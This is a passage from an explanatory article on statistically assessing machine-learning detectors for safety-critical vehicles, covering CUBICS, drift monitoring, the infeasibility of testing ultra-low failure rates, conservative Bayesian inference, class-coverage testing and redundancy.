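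A good detector is also less likely to pass. One that misses 1% of images in every condition has a 79% chance of missing none of 23 images, but only a 1.6% chance of missing none of 410. For it to pass more often, the ten tests would have to be longer and allow some misses.

A developer who will release the detector only if it passes all ten tests doesn't have to divide δ. A detector that is too weak in even one condition can pass them all only if it passes that condition's test by luck, which has a probability of at most δ. Ten tests of 23 images, or 230 in total, are therefore enough for this claim at 95% confidence. The developer does have to divide δ to release the detector for whichever conditions it passes, or to put all ten upper bounds into the weighted sum. In *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, where thresholds chosen in one condition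 sometimes exceeded their limit in another, Patel and Jung advise dividing δ more broadly, for any argument that relies on several results at once.

### CUBICS

Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, propose a way to keep such estimates up to date for every "situation", a combination of conditions such as fog at dawn or dusk. The method counts the detector's hits and misses in each situation and calculates an expected hit rate and an uncertainty, which is 2/(n + 2) after n observations. With no data, the expected rate is 0.5 and the uncertainty is 1. If the system gives rain a probability of 80%, the method adds 0.8 of the observation to the count for rain and 0.2 to the count for dry weather. It then weights the situations by how often they occur to get one overall estimate.

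Herd and colleagues applied this to a network that detects people in a large dataset of American street scenes.

| Situation | People found | People missed | Expected hit rate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.653 | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.650 | 0.0005 |
| Rainy, night | 218 | 157 | 0.581 | 0.0053 |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.250 | 0.0833 |

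The weighted estimate is also 0.653, because the weights come from the same dataset, but its uncertainty is about 21 times higher than the simple count's. That uncertainty reflects how little is known about rare situations and their frequency.

Herd and colleagues list foggy dawn and dusk as a situation where performance appears adequate but more data is needed. If the network found 65% of people in such fog, it would find 5 or fewer out of 22 only about once in 18,000 tests, assuming the 22 cases were independent. They may not be, since several people can appear in one image, but the result already looks like a weakness of the network and not just a lack of data.

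The uncertainty in CUBICS is not an error probability, so the method can't replace an upper confidence bound, but it can show where to test next. It also depends on someone defining the right situations, and their number grows quickly with each added property. Ten yes-or-no properties give 1,024 combinations. Even the simplest test of the sign detector, with no misses and δ = 0.05 divided among all the combinations, would take 75 images for each, or 76,800 in total.

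### Noticing drift after deployment

A correct test can become outdated when airports install new lights or a camera lens ages. CUBICS weights old and new observations equally, which Herd and colleagues acknowledge can make its estimates overconfident after a change.

SafeML is a method for detecting such changes without labels. It stores the distribution of each feature of the training data, collects recent inputs in a buffer, and measures the statistical distance between the two. If the distance exceeds a threshold, the system can prompt a person to take over. In *Keep your Distance*, Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues choose the buffer size with power analysis, which calculates how many samples are needed to detect a difference of a given size. In a driving simulation where a model classified driving styles, this gave at most 91 samples. They added a reserve of 30% and settled on 120, or four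 seconds at 30 frames per second.

This number seems too low for most safety purposes. If the correlation between frames takes a second to fade, as in the earlier example, four seconds of video is equivalent to only about two independent frames. Farhad and colleagues also gave the monitor a fairly easy task, distinguishing batches the model got entirely wrong from batches it got at least 80% right. The monitor did this reasonably well for moderate drivers and much worse for dangerous ones.

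A gradual decline is harder to detect. Suppose that the sign detector's miss rate has been 0.1, and that a monitor with correct labels should raise a false alarm in 1% of tests and notice a real increase in 90%. NIST's planning formula gives these sample sizes:

| Miss rate rises from 0.1 to | Independent images needed |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 40 |
| 0.2 | about 150 |
| 0.15 | about 530 |
| 0.124 | about 2,180 |

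The number grows roughly with the inverse square of the increase. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) proves a bound that scales in much the same way for monitors without labels. Its bound on the delay also grows with the number of normal inputs before the change, so a later shift may take longer to detect.

Another problem is that false alarms accumulate when tests are repeated. A monitor that tests every four seconds with a 1% false alarm rate per test will raise a false alarm about every seven minutes. "Anytime-valid" methods avoid this by limiting the chance of ever raising a false alarm, much as the betting test described earlier does.

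A monitor without labels also can't show whether a change in the inputs is harmful, as *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026) points out. New paint on the terminal buildings might trigger an alarm without affecting the miss rate. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) describes a more direct method for when labels are available. It continually calculates a lower confidence bound on the model's recent error rate. If that bound is above the original error rate, the model may need retraining.

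For the sign detector, the airport map could supply the labels by showing when an aircraft passed a No Entry sign. At two signs per flight and one independent image per sign, collecting 2,180 images would take about 1,090 flights. Detecting a rise to 0.124 would take about three days for a fleet making 400 flights a day, but nine months for a single aircraft making four.

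## Very low miss rates and evidence beyond testing

The sign detector's developer can show by testing that it meets its objective, because a missed sign counts as a minor failure. The strictest limit in the FAA's circular, 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, applies to failures that could destroy an aircraft. By the zero-miss formula, showing with 95% confidence that a system meets this limit takes about 3 billion flight hours without a failure. One aircraft would have to fly non-stop for 342,000 years, and a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year each would need 1,000 years. A single failure would raise the requirement to 4.74 billion hours.

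With two signs on each four-hour flight, this limit would allow the sign detector to fail on only one approach in 500 million. The direct test would grow from 14,978 approaches to about 1.5 billion.

### The argument against testing for such rates

Butler and Finelli (1993) argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that no statistical test can establish such low failure rates for software. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached the same conclusion that year.

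1. Life-critical systems need a failure probability of about 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹ for missions of 1 to 10 hours.
2. Software fails with some small probability on each input, because its inputs arrive at random.
3. Testers who see only whether the program fails have to run it for about as long as it takes, on average, to fail once.
4. Every known shortcut either takes too long as well or relies on an assumption that is just as hard to test.

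The first premise is a choice that society could revise, and the second applies to the sign detector too. The third is mostly arithmetic. Butler and Finelli consider a system with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour mission, which is ten times stricter than 10⁻⁹ per hour. Such a system runs for an average of 10 billion hours, or 1.1 million years, before its first failure. Testing ten copies at once reduces this to 114,000 years, and testing 10,000 would still take 114 years.

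Faster computers have weakened this part of the argument. With 1,000 computers, each running the software 1,000 times faster than real time, 1.1 million years of testing would take about one year. But somebody would still have to record or simulate 10 billion hours of realistic inputs, and simulated hours count only if the simulation matches reality. The self-driving car company Waymo, for example, had driven over 20 million miles autonomously on public roads by 2020 but had simulated more than 10 billion, according to *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020).

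One of the shortcuts in the fourth premise is a reliability growth model. Developers normally fix each fault they find, and the model uses the falling failure rate to predict the rate after the latest fix. Butler and Finelli apply one to an experiment in which a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.00077 as developers removed bugs. A flight control system that receives ten inputs per second would need a failure probability of 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. If the trend continued, the program would reach that probability after 23 fixes, but the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. For the other five programs in the experiment, the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years to appear.

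Retraining a neural network on its failures can introduce new errors, which makes such predictions even less dependable. Zhao and colleagues likewise advise against basing safety claims on how quickly the number of human takeovers in self-driving cars is falling.

The argument seems sound when the only evidence is test runs and their results. Every way around it adds some other kind of knowledge, and the safety claim then depends on that knowledge.

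### Starting with prior evidence

An assessor usually knows something about a system before testing it. Engineers may have verified part of it mathematically, or similar systems may have a good record. Bayesian inference combines this knowledge with the test results, but it normally requires a complete prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. Hardly anyone can justify such a distribution in detail, and the details strongly affect the result when a test produces no failures.

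Conservative Bayesian inference requires much less. Zhao and colleagues apply it to fatal accidents of self-driving cars, and the assessor supplies only three numbers:

- the goal g, a failure rate that the developers tried to achieve
- the prior confidence θ that the system has achieved it
- a floor, the lowest failure rate that current technology allows, since even a car with perfect software can burst a tyre

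Many prior distributions agree with these numbers, and the method uses the one that gives the lowest confidence after the test. If the test has no failures, this worst case contains only two possible failure rates. With probability θ, the system is exactly at the goal. Otherwise it is just above the limit p′, because a bad system is most likely to survive the test there. By Bayes' theorem, the confidence that the system meets the limit after n miles without a failure is then

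θ(1 − g)^n / [θ(1 − g)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p′)^n]

Unlike the 1 − δ of the earlier sections, this confidence is a degree of belief about one particular system.

Zhao and colleagues set the limit at the 2013 fatality rate for human drivers in the United States, 1.09 per 100 million miles. The goal is one hundredth of that rate.

| Method | Prior confidence in the goal | Fatality-free miles for 95% confidence |
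|---|---|---|
| Classical (zero-miss formula) | none | 275 million |
| Conservative Bayesian | 0.9 | 69 million |
| Conservative Bayesian | 0.1 | 476 million |

With these values, the method saves miles only if the prior confidence is above roughly 50%. An assessor with a prior confidence of 95% wouldn't need any test miles, so the result can depend heavily on the prior.

The test of 69 million miles is rather weak evidence. A car exactly as dangerous as a human driver would complete it without a fatality 47% of the time, so passing only improves the odds from 9:1 to 19:1. If the assessor was too optimistic and the prior confidence should have been 50%, the confidence after the test is 68% instead of 95%. If it should have been 10%, the confidence after the test is only 19%. The test results would look the same in all three cases, so they wouldn't reveal the mistake.

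With a limit of 4.12 × 10⁻⁹ and one fatality during the test, the method requires 3.88 billion miles even at a prior confidence of 0.9, compared with 1.15 billion for the exact binomial bound. The difference is mainly due to the floor, which Zhao and colleagues set at 10⁻¹⁵. In the worst case, a car that has achieved its goal is right at the floor and should almost never have a fatal accident, so a single one casts serious doubt on whether the car has achieved it. The floor makes no difference in a test without fatalities, but after one fatality, raising it to 10⁻¹² would reduce the requirement to about 2.2 billion miles.

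The method can also carry evidence over from an old version of a car to a new one. Suppose the old version has completed its 69 million miles. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the new version needs no further miles. At 99% certainty it needs another 19 million, and at 80% about 170 million, which is more than the original test. Developers who frequently retrain a network can seldom be certain that it hasn't got worse.

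Prior confidence could usefully shorten the sign detector's test. With a prior confidence of 0.9 that the system fails on at most 2 × 10⁻⁵ of approaches, the direct test would need about 4,150 approaches instead of 14,978. However, the same prior confidence in a goal of 10⁻¹¹ would only reduce the 3 billion flight hours to about 755 million. No test under this method can support a limit stricter than the goal, because the three numbers don't specify how likely such a low rate is.

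The assessor also has to justify the prior confidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest looking at how many similar systems, verified in a similar way, turned out to be free of dangerous faults. They expect the strongest evidence to come from simple safety subsystems, such as one that stops the car. Engineers can build these without machine learning and verify them by conventional methods. A prior confidence of 0.9 seems defensible for such a subsystem but would be much harder to defend for a neural network that recognises signs.

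### Dividing the input space into cells

Some prior evidence could come from examining the network itself. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues estimate the probability that a classifier gets a random input wrong. They use the same kind of weighted sum we used for weather conditions in the previous section, but over very small cells of the input space instead of broad conditions.

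1. The assessor divides the input space into cells so small that all inputs in a cell should have the same correct label.
2. Data from operation show how often inputs fall into each cell. Because many cells contain no recorded input, a statistical method spreads each recorded input over its surroundings.
3. In each cell, the assessor generates many slightly different inputs and measures the proportion that the network gets wrong.
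4. The assessor multiplies each cell's error rate by its frequency of use and adds up the results.

The main advantage is that the generated inputs need no labelling, since they share the label of the original. Making a thousand altered copies of one image costs almost nothing compared with collecting a thousand independent photographs of signs. The method also measures how close the network came to an error, which ordinary tests ignore. If the network recognises a sign in a photograph but misses it in 5% of the slightly altered copies, this method records a 5% risk of a miss where an ordinary test would record only a hit.

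The method assumes that small changes leave the correct label unchanged, that the generated inputs resemble those that occur in use, and that the frequencies are accurate. Images also have far too many cells to examine them all. Splitting each pixel's brightness range in half gives 2^10,000 cells for a picture of 100 × 100 pixels. Neural networks called variational auto-encoders can compress each image into a few numbers, but even then an assessor can examine only some of the cells, which brings back sampling error.

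Dong and colleagues try their methods on synthetic and benchmark datasets, a simulated underwater vehicle, a real ground vehicle and a healthcare application. Such case studies can show that the calculation is practical on different kinds of systems. But checking a very low estimate against actual failures would take the enormous test that the method is meant to avoid. The method therefore seems more suitable as a source of prior confidence than as final proof, and Dong and colleagues suggest using it this way.

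### Classes of error on the railway

A detector may also have a blind spot that testing did not reveal. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023) address this problem for driverless freight trains, which have to recognise obstacles on the track. They put two images in the same class if one can be gradually changed into the other without altering the network's output at any point.

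Drawing random images until every class has appeared is like buying packets of picture cards until the collection is complete. Mathematicians call this the coupon collector's problem. If an image falls into class i with probability p_i, the average number of images needed is

∫ [1 − Π(1 − e^(−p_i·x))] dx, integrated from x = 0 to ∞

The product runs over all classes. If each of the L classes has the same probability q, the formula simplifies to (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/L) / q. The average wait for one particular class is 1/q, and seeing all L takes several times longer because the last few classes are slow to appear.

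Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023), in *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*, work through an invented example. It has ten types of obstacle, and at most two appear at once, which gives 55 combinations. With three classes of misses for each combination, there are 165 such classes, plus another 165 for false alarms. Misses make up 2% of all images, and so do false alarms, so each class has a probability of about 0.00012. (Half of the images contain an obstacle, so the detector's miss rate is actually 4%.)

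| Step in the invented example | Images |
|---|---|
| Average number until every class has appeared | 52,617 |
| One batch, which covered every class in all simulations | 90,000 |
| Full test of five batches | 450,000 |
| Plain test without classes, at 99.9% confidence and a margin of 0.001 | about 370,000 |

Peleska and colleagues then simulate how rare an undiscovered class must be to go unnoticed. A class with a probability of 10⁻⁴ appeared in every batch, but one with a probability of 10⁻⁵ was missing from one of the five. They conclude that an undiscovered class can have a probability of at most about 10⁻⁵.

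The zero-miss formula gives a similar answer without a simulation. A class with a probability of 10⁻⁵ would have a 1.1% chance of not appearing in any of the 450,000 images, so the confidence that an unseen class is rarer than this is 98.9%. At 99.9% confidence, the bound is 1.5 × 10⁻⁵. If the developer identifies the known classes before the test, and every test image belongs to one of them, the same bound applies to the combined probability of all undiscovered classes.

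These results depend on finding the network's classes and telling which one a new image belongs to. Peleska and colleagues had no public dataset of real railway obstacles, so they assumed the number of classes, and a real network could have many more. With 100 times as many classes, each 100 times rarer, covering them all would take about 9 million images on average instead of 52,617.

Peleska and colleagues prefer their method to the plain test because they think it is hard to show that randomly chosen images are representative. The classes help with this, since they show whether the test has covered every known way the network goes wrong. But both tests draw their images from the same database. If the database has no pictures of fallen trees, neither test will reveal that the network misses them.

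### Checking every possible input

Sampling is unnecessary if a developer can check every input. Christensen and colleagues do this for two simplified collision-avoidance systems, one that advises pilots to turn and one that advises them to climb or descend. Both systems start from a table that gives the best advice for each combination of positions, speeds and other values. A full-scale system's table would take up hundreds of gigabytes, but a current flight management computer has about 512 megabytes of memory. Neural networks can reproduce most of the table in much less space.

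The turning system uses 40 networks, each with 53,792 possible inputs, and the climbing system uses nine, each with 4,053,465. Christensen and colleagues test all of these inputs, about 38.6 million in total, and compare each result with the original table. In the best designs, the networks are right for at least 97% of the inputs, and a small extra table supplies the correct advice for the rest. For the turning system, combining the networks with this table reduces the required storage almost a thousandfold.

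The result needs no confidence level, since the combined system gives the correct advice at every point of the grid. Overfitting isn't a problem either, because the training data include every input on the grid and the network should memorise them.

The guarantee covers only the grid points, though, and real aircraft can be anywhere between them. An earlier study used formal verification to cover continuous ranges of inputs. It tried to prove the network right throughout each of 304,000 small boxes and stored the table's advice for the boxes where the proof failed. That study kept both aircraft at constant speeds and considered only one value for the time until their closest approach. The systems of Christensen and colleagues are also much simpler than the real ones, whose input spaces are up to 10,000 times larger. Even a perfect copy of the original table would repeat any unsafe advice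 in it.

Cameras can produce far too many different images for this approach. Even a small greyscale image, with 100 × 100 pixels and 256 brightness levels, has 256^10,000 possible versions, a number with more than 24,000 digits. No table lists the correct answer for each of them. A list of known errors would hardly help, because a camera almost never produces exactly the same image twice.

A developer could instead use a simulator to test the detector on every combination of chosen values for scene properties such as distance, angle and brightness. Ten properties with 20 values each would give about 10 trillion scenes, which 1,000 computers could check in about four months if each processed 1,000 images per second. The test wouldn't cover anything the simulator leaves out, such as an unusual smear on the lens.

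### Redundant detectors and common failures

If a system has redundant detectors, each one can miss more often, because the system misses an object only if all of them miss it. If the detectors fail independently, their miss probabilities multiply. The system can then meet a limit of one in a million with two detectors that each have a miss probability of 0.001, or with three at 0.01 each. By the rule of three, testing each detector on about 3,000 samples if there are two, or 300 if there are three, could replace a test of the whole system on 3 million.

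Gleirscher and colleagues use this principle for their freight train. It has three pairs of channels, and in each pair one channel uses a neural network and the other preferably uses conventional image processing. If each channel has a 0.04 probability of missing an obstacle, the probability is 0.0016 that both channels in a pair miss it and 4.1 × 10⁻⁹ that all three pairs do. Assuming the train meets an obstacle or poor visibility twice a day, this gives 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ dangerous misses per hour, about 1/300 of the tolerable rate of 10⁻⁷. The design also produces more false alarms, since the train brakes if any of the six channels reports an obstacle. If each channel had a 1% false alarm rate, independently of the others, the train would brake unnecessarily in nearly 6% of cases.

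Failures shared by all the channels can cancel the benefit. If all six channels missed just one obstacle in about 830,000, perhaps because it looked just like the track bed, those misses alone would reach the tolerable rate. Ruling out such a joint miss rate at 95% confidence would take about 2.5 million independent obstacles without a joint miss. Gleirscher and colleagues propose a statistical test of whether the two channels in a pair rely on the same pixels. The test could reveal that the channels work in similar ways, but two channels that rely on different parts of a rock's image may still both miss the rock in bad light.

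Butler and Finelli show how easily a feasible test can miss such a problem. Suppose three versions of a program each fail once in 100,000 hours, and the system fails whenever two of them fail together. If the versions failed independently, the system would fail about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ times per hour. If joint failures instead occur at a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, the system is over 300 times worse, yet 100 years of testing would have a 92% chance of showing no joint failure. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, joint failures among 27 separately written versions of a program occurred on far more of a million test inputs than independence would predict. The railway standard EN 50129 allows designers to rely on redundancy only against random hardware faults, so Gleirscher and colleagues must base their case on a different standard.

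The sign detector's voting rule is also a form of redundancy, but it uses 12 images instead of several detectors. If the detector were allowed at most one failure in 500 million approaches and the images were independent, the limit on the miss rate per image would fall only from 0.124 to about 0.022. A test of 133 images without a miss would be enough to show that the detector meets this limit at 95% confidence. Without the independence assumption, it would take about 1.5 billion approaches to show that the detector fails at most once in 500 million.
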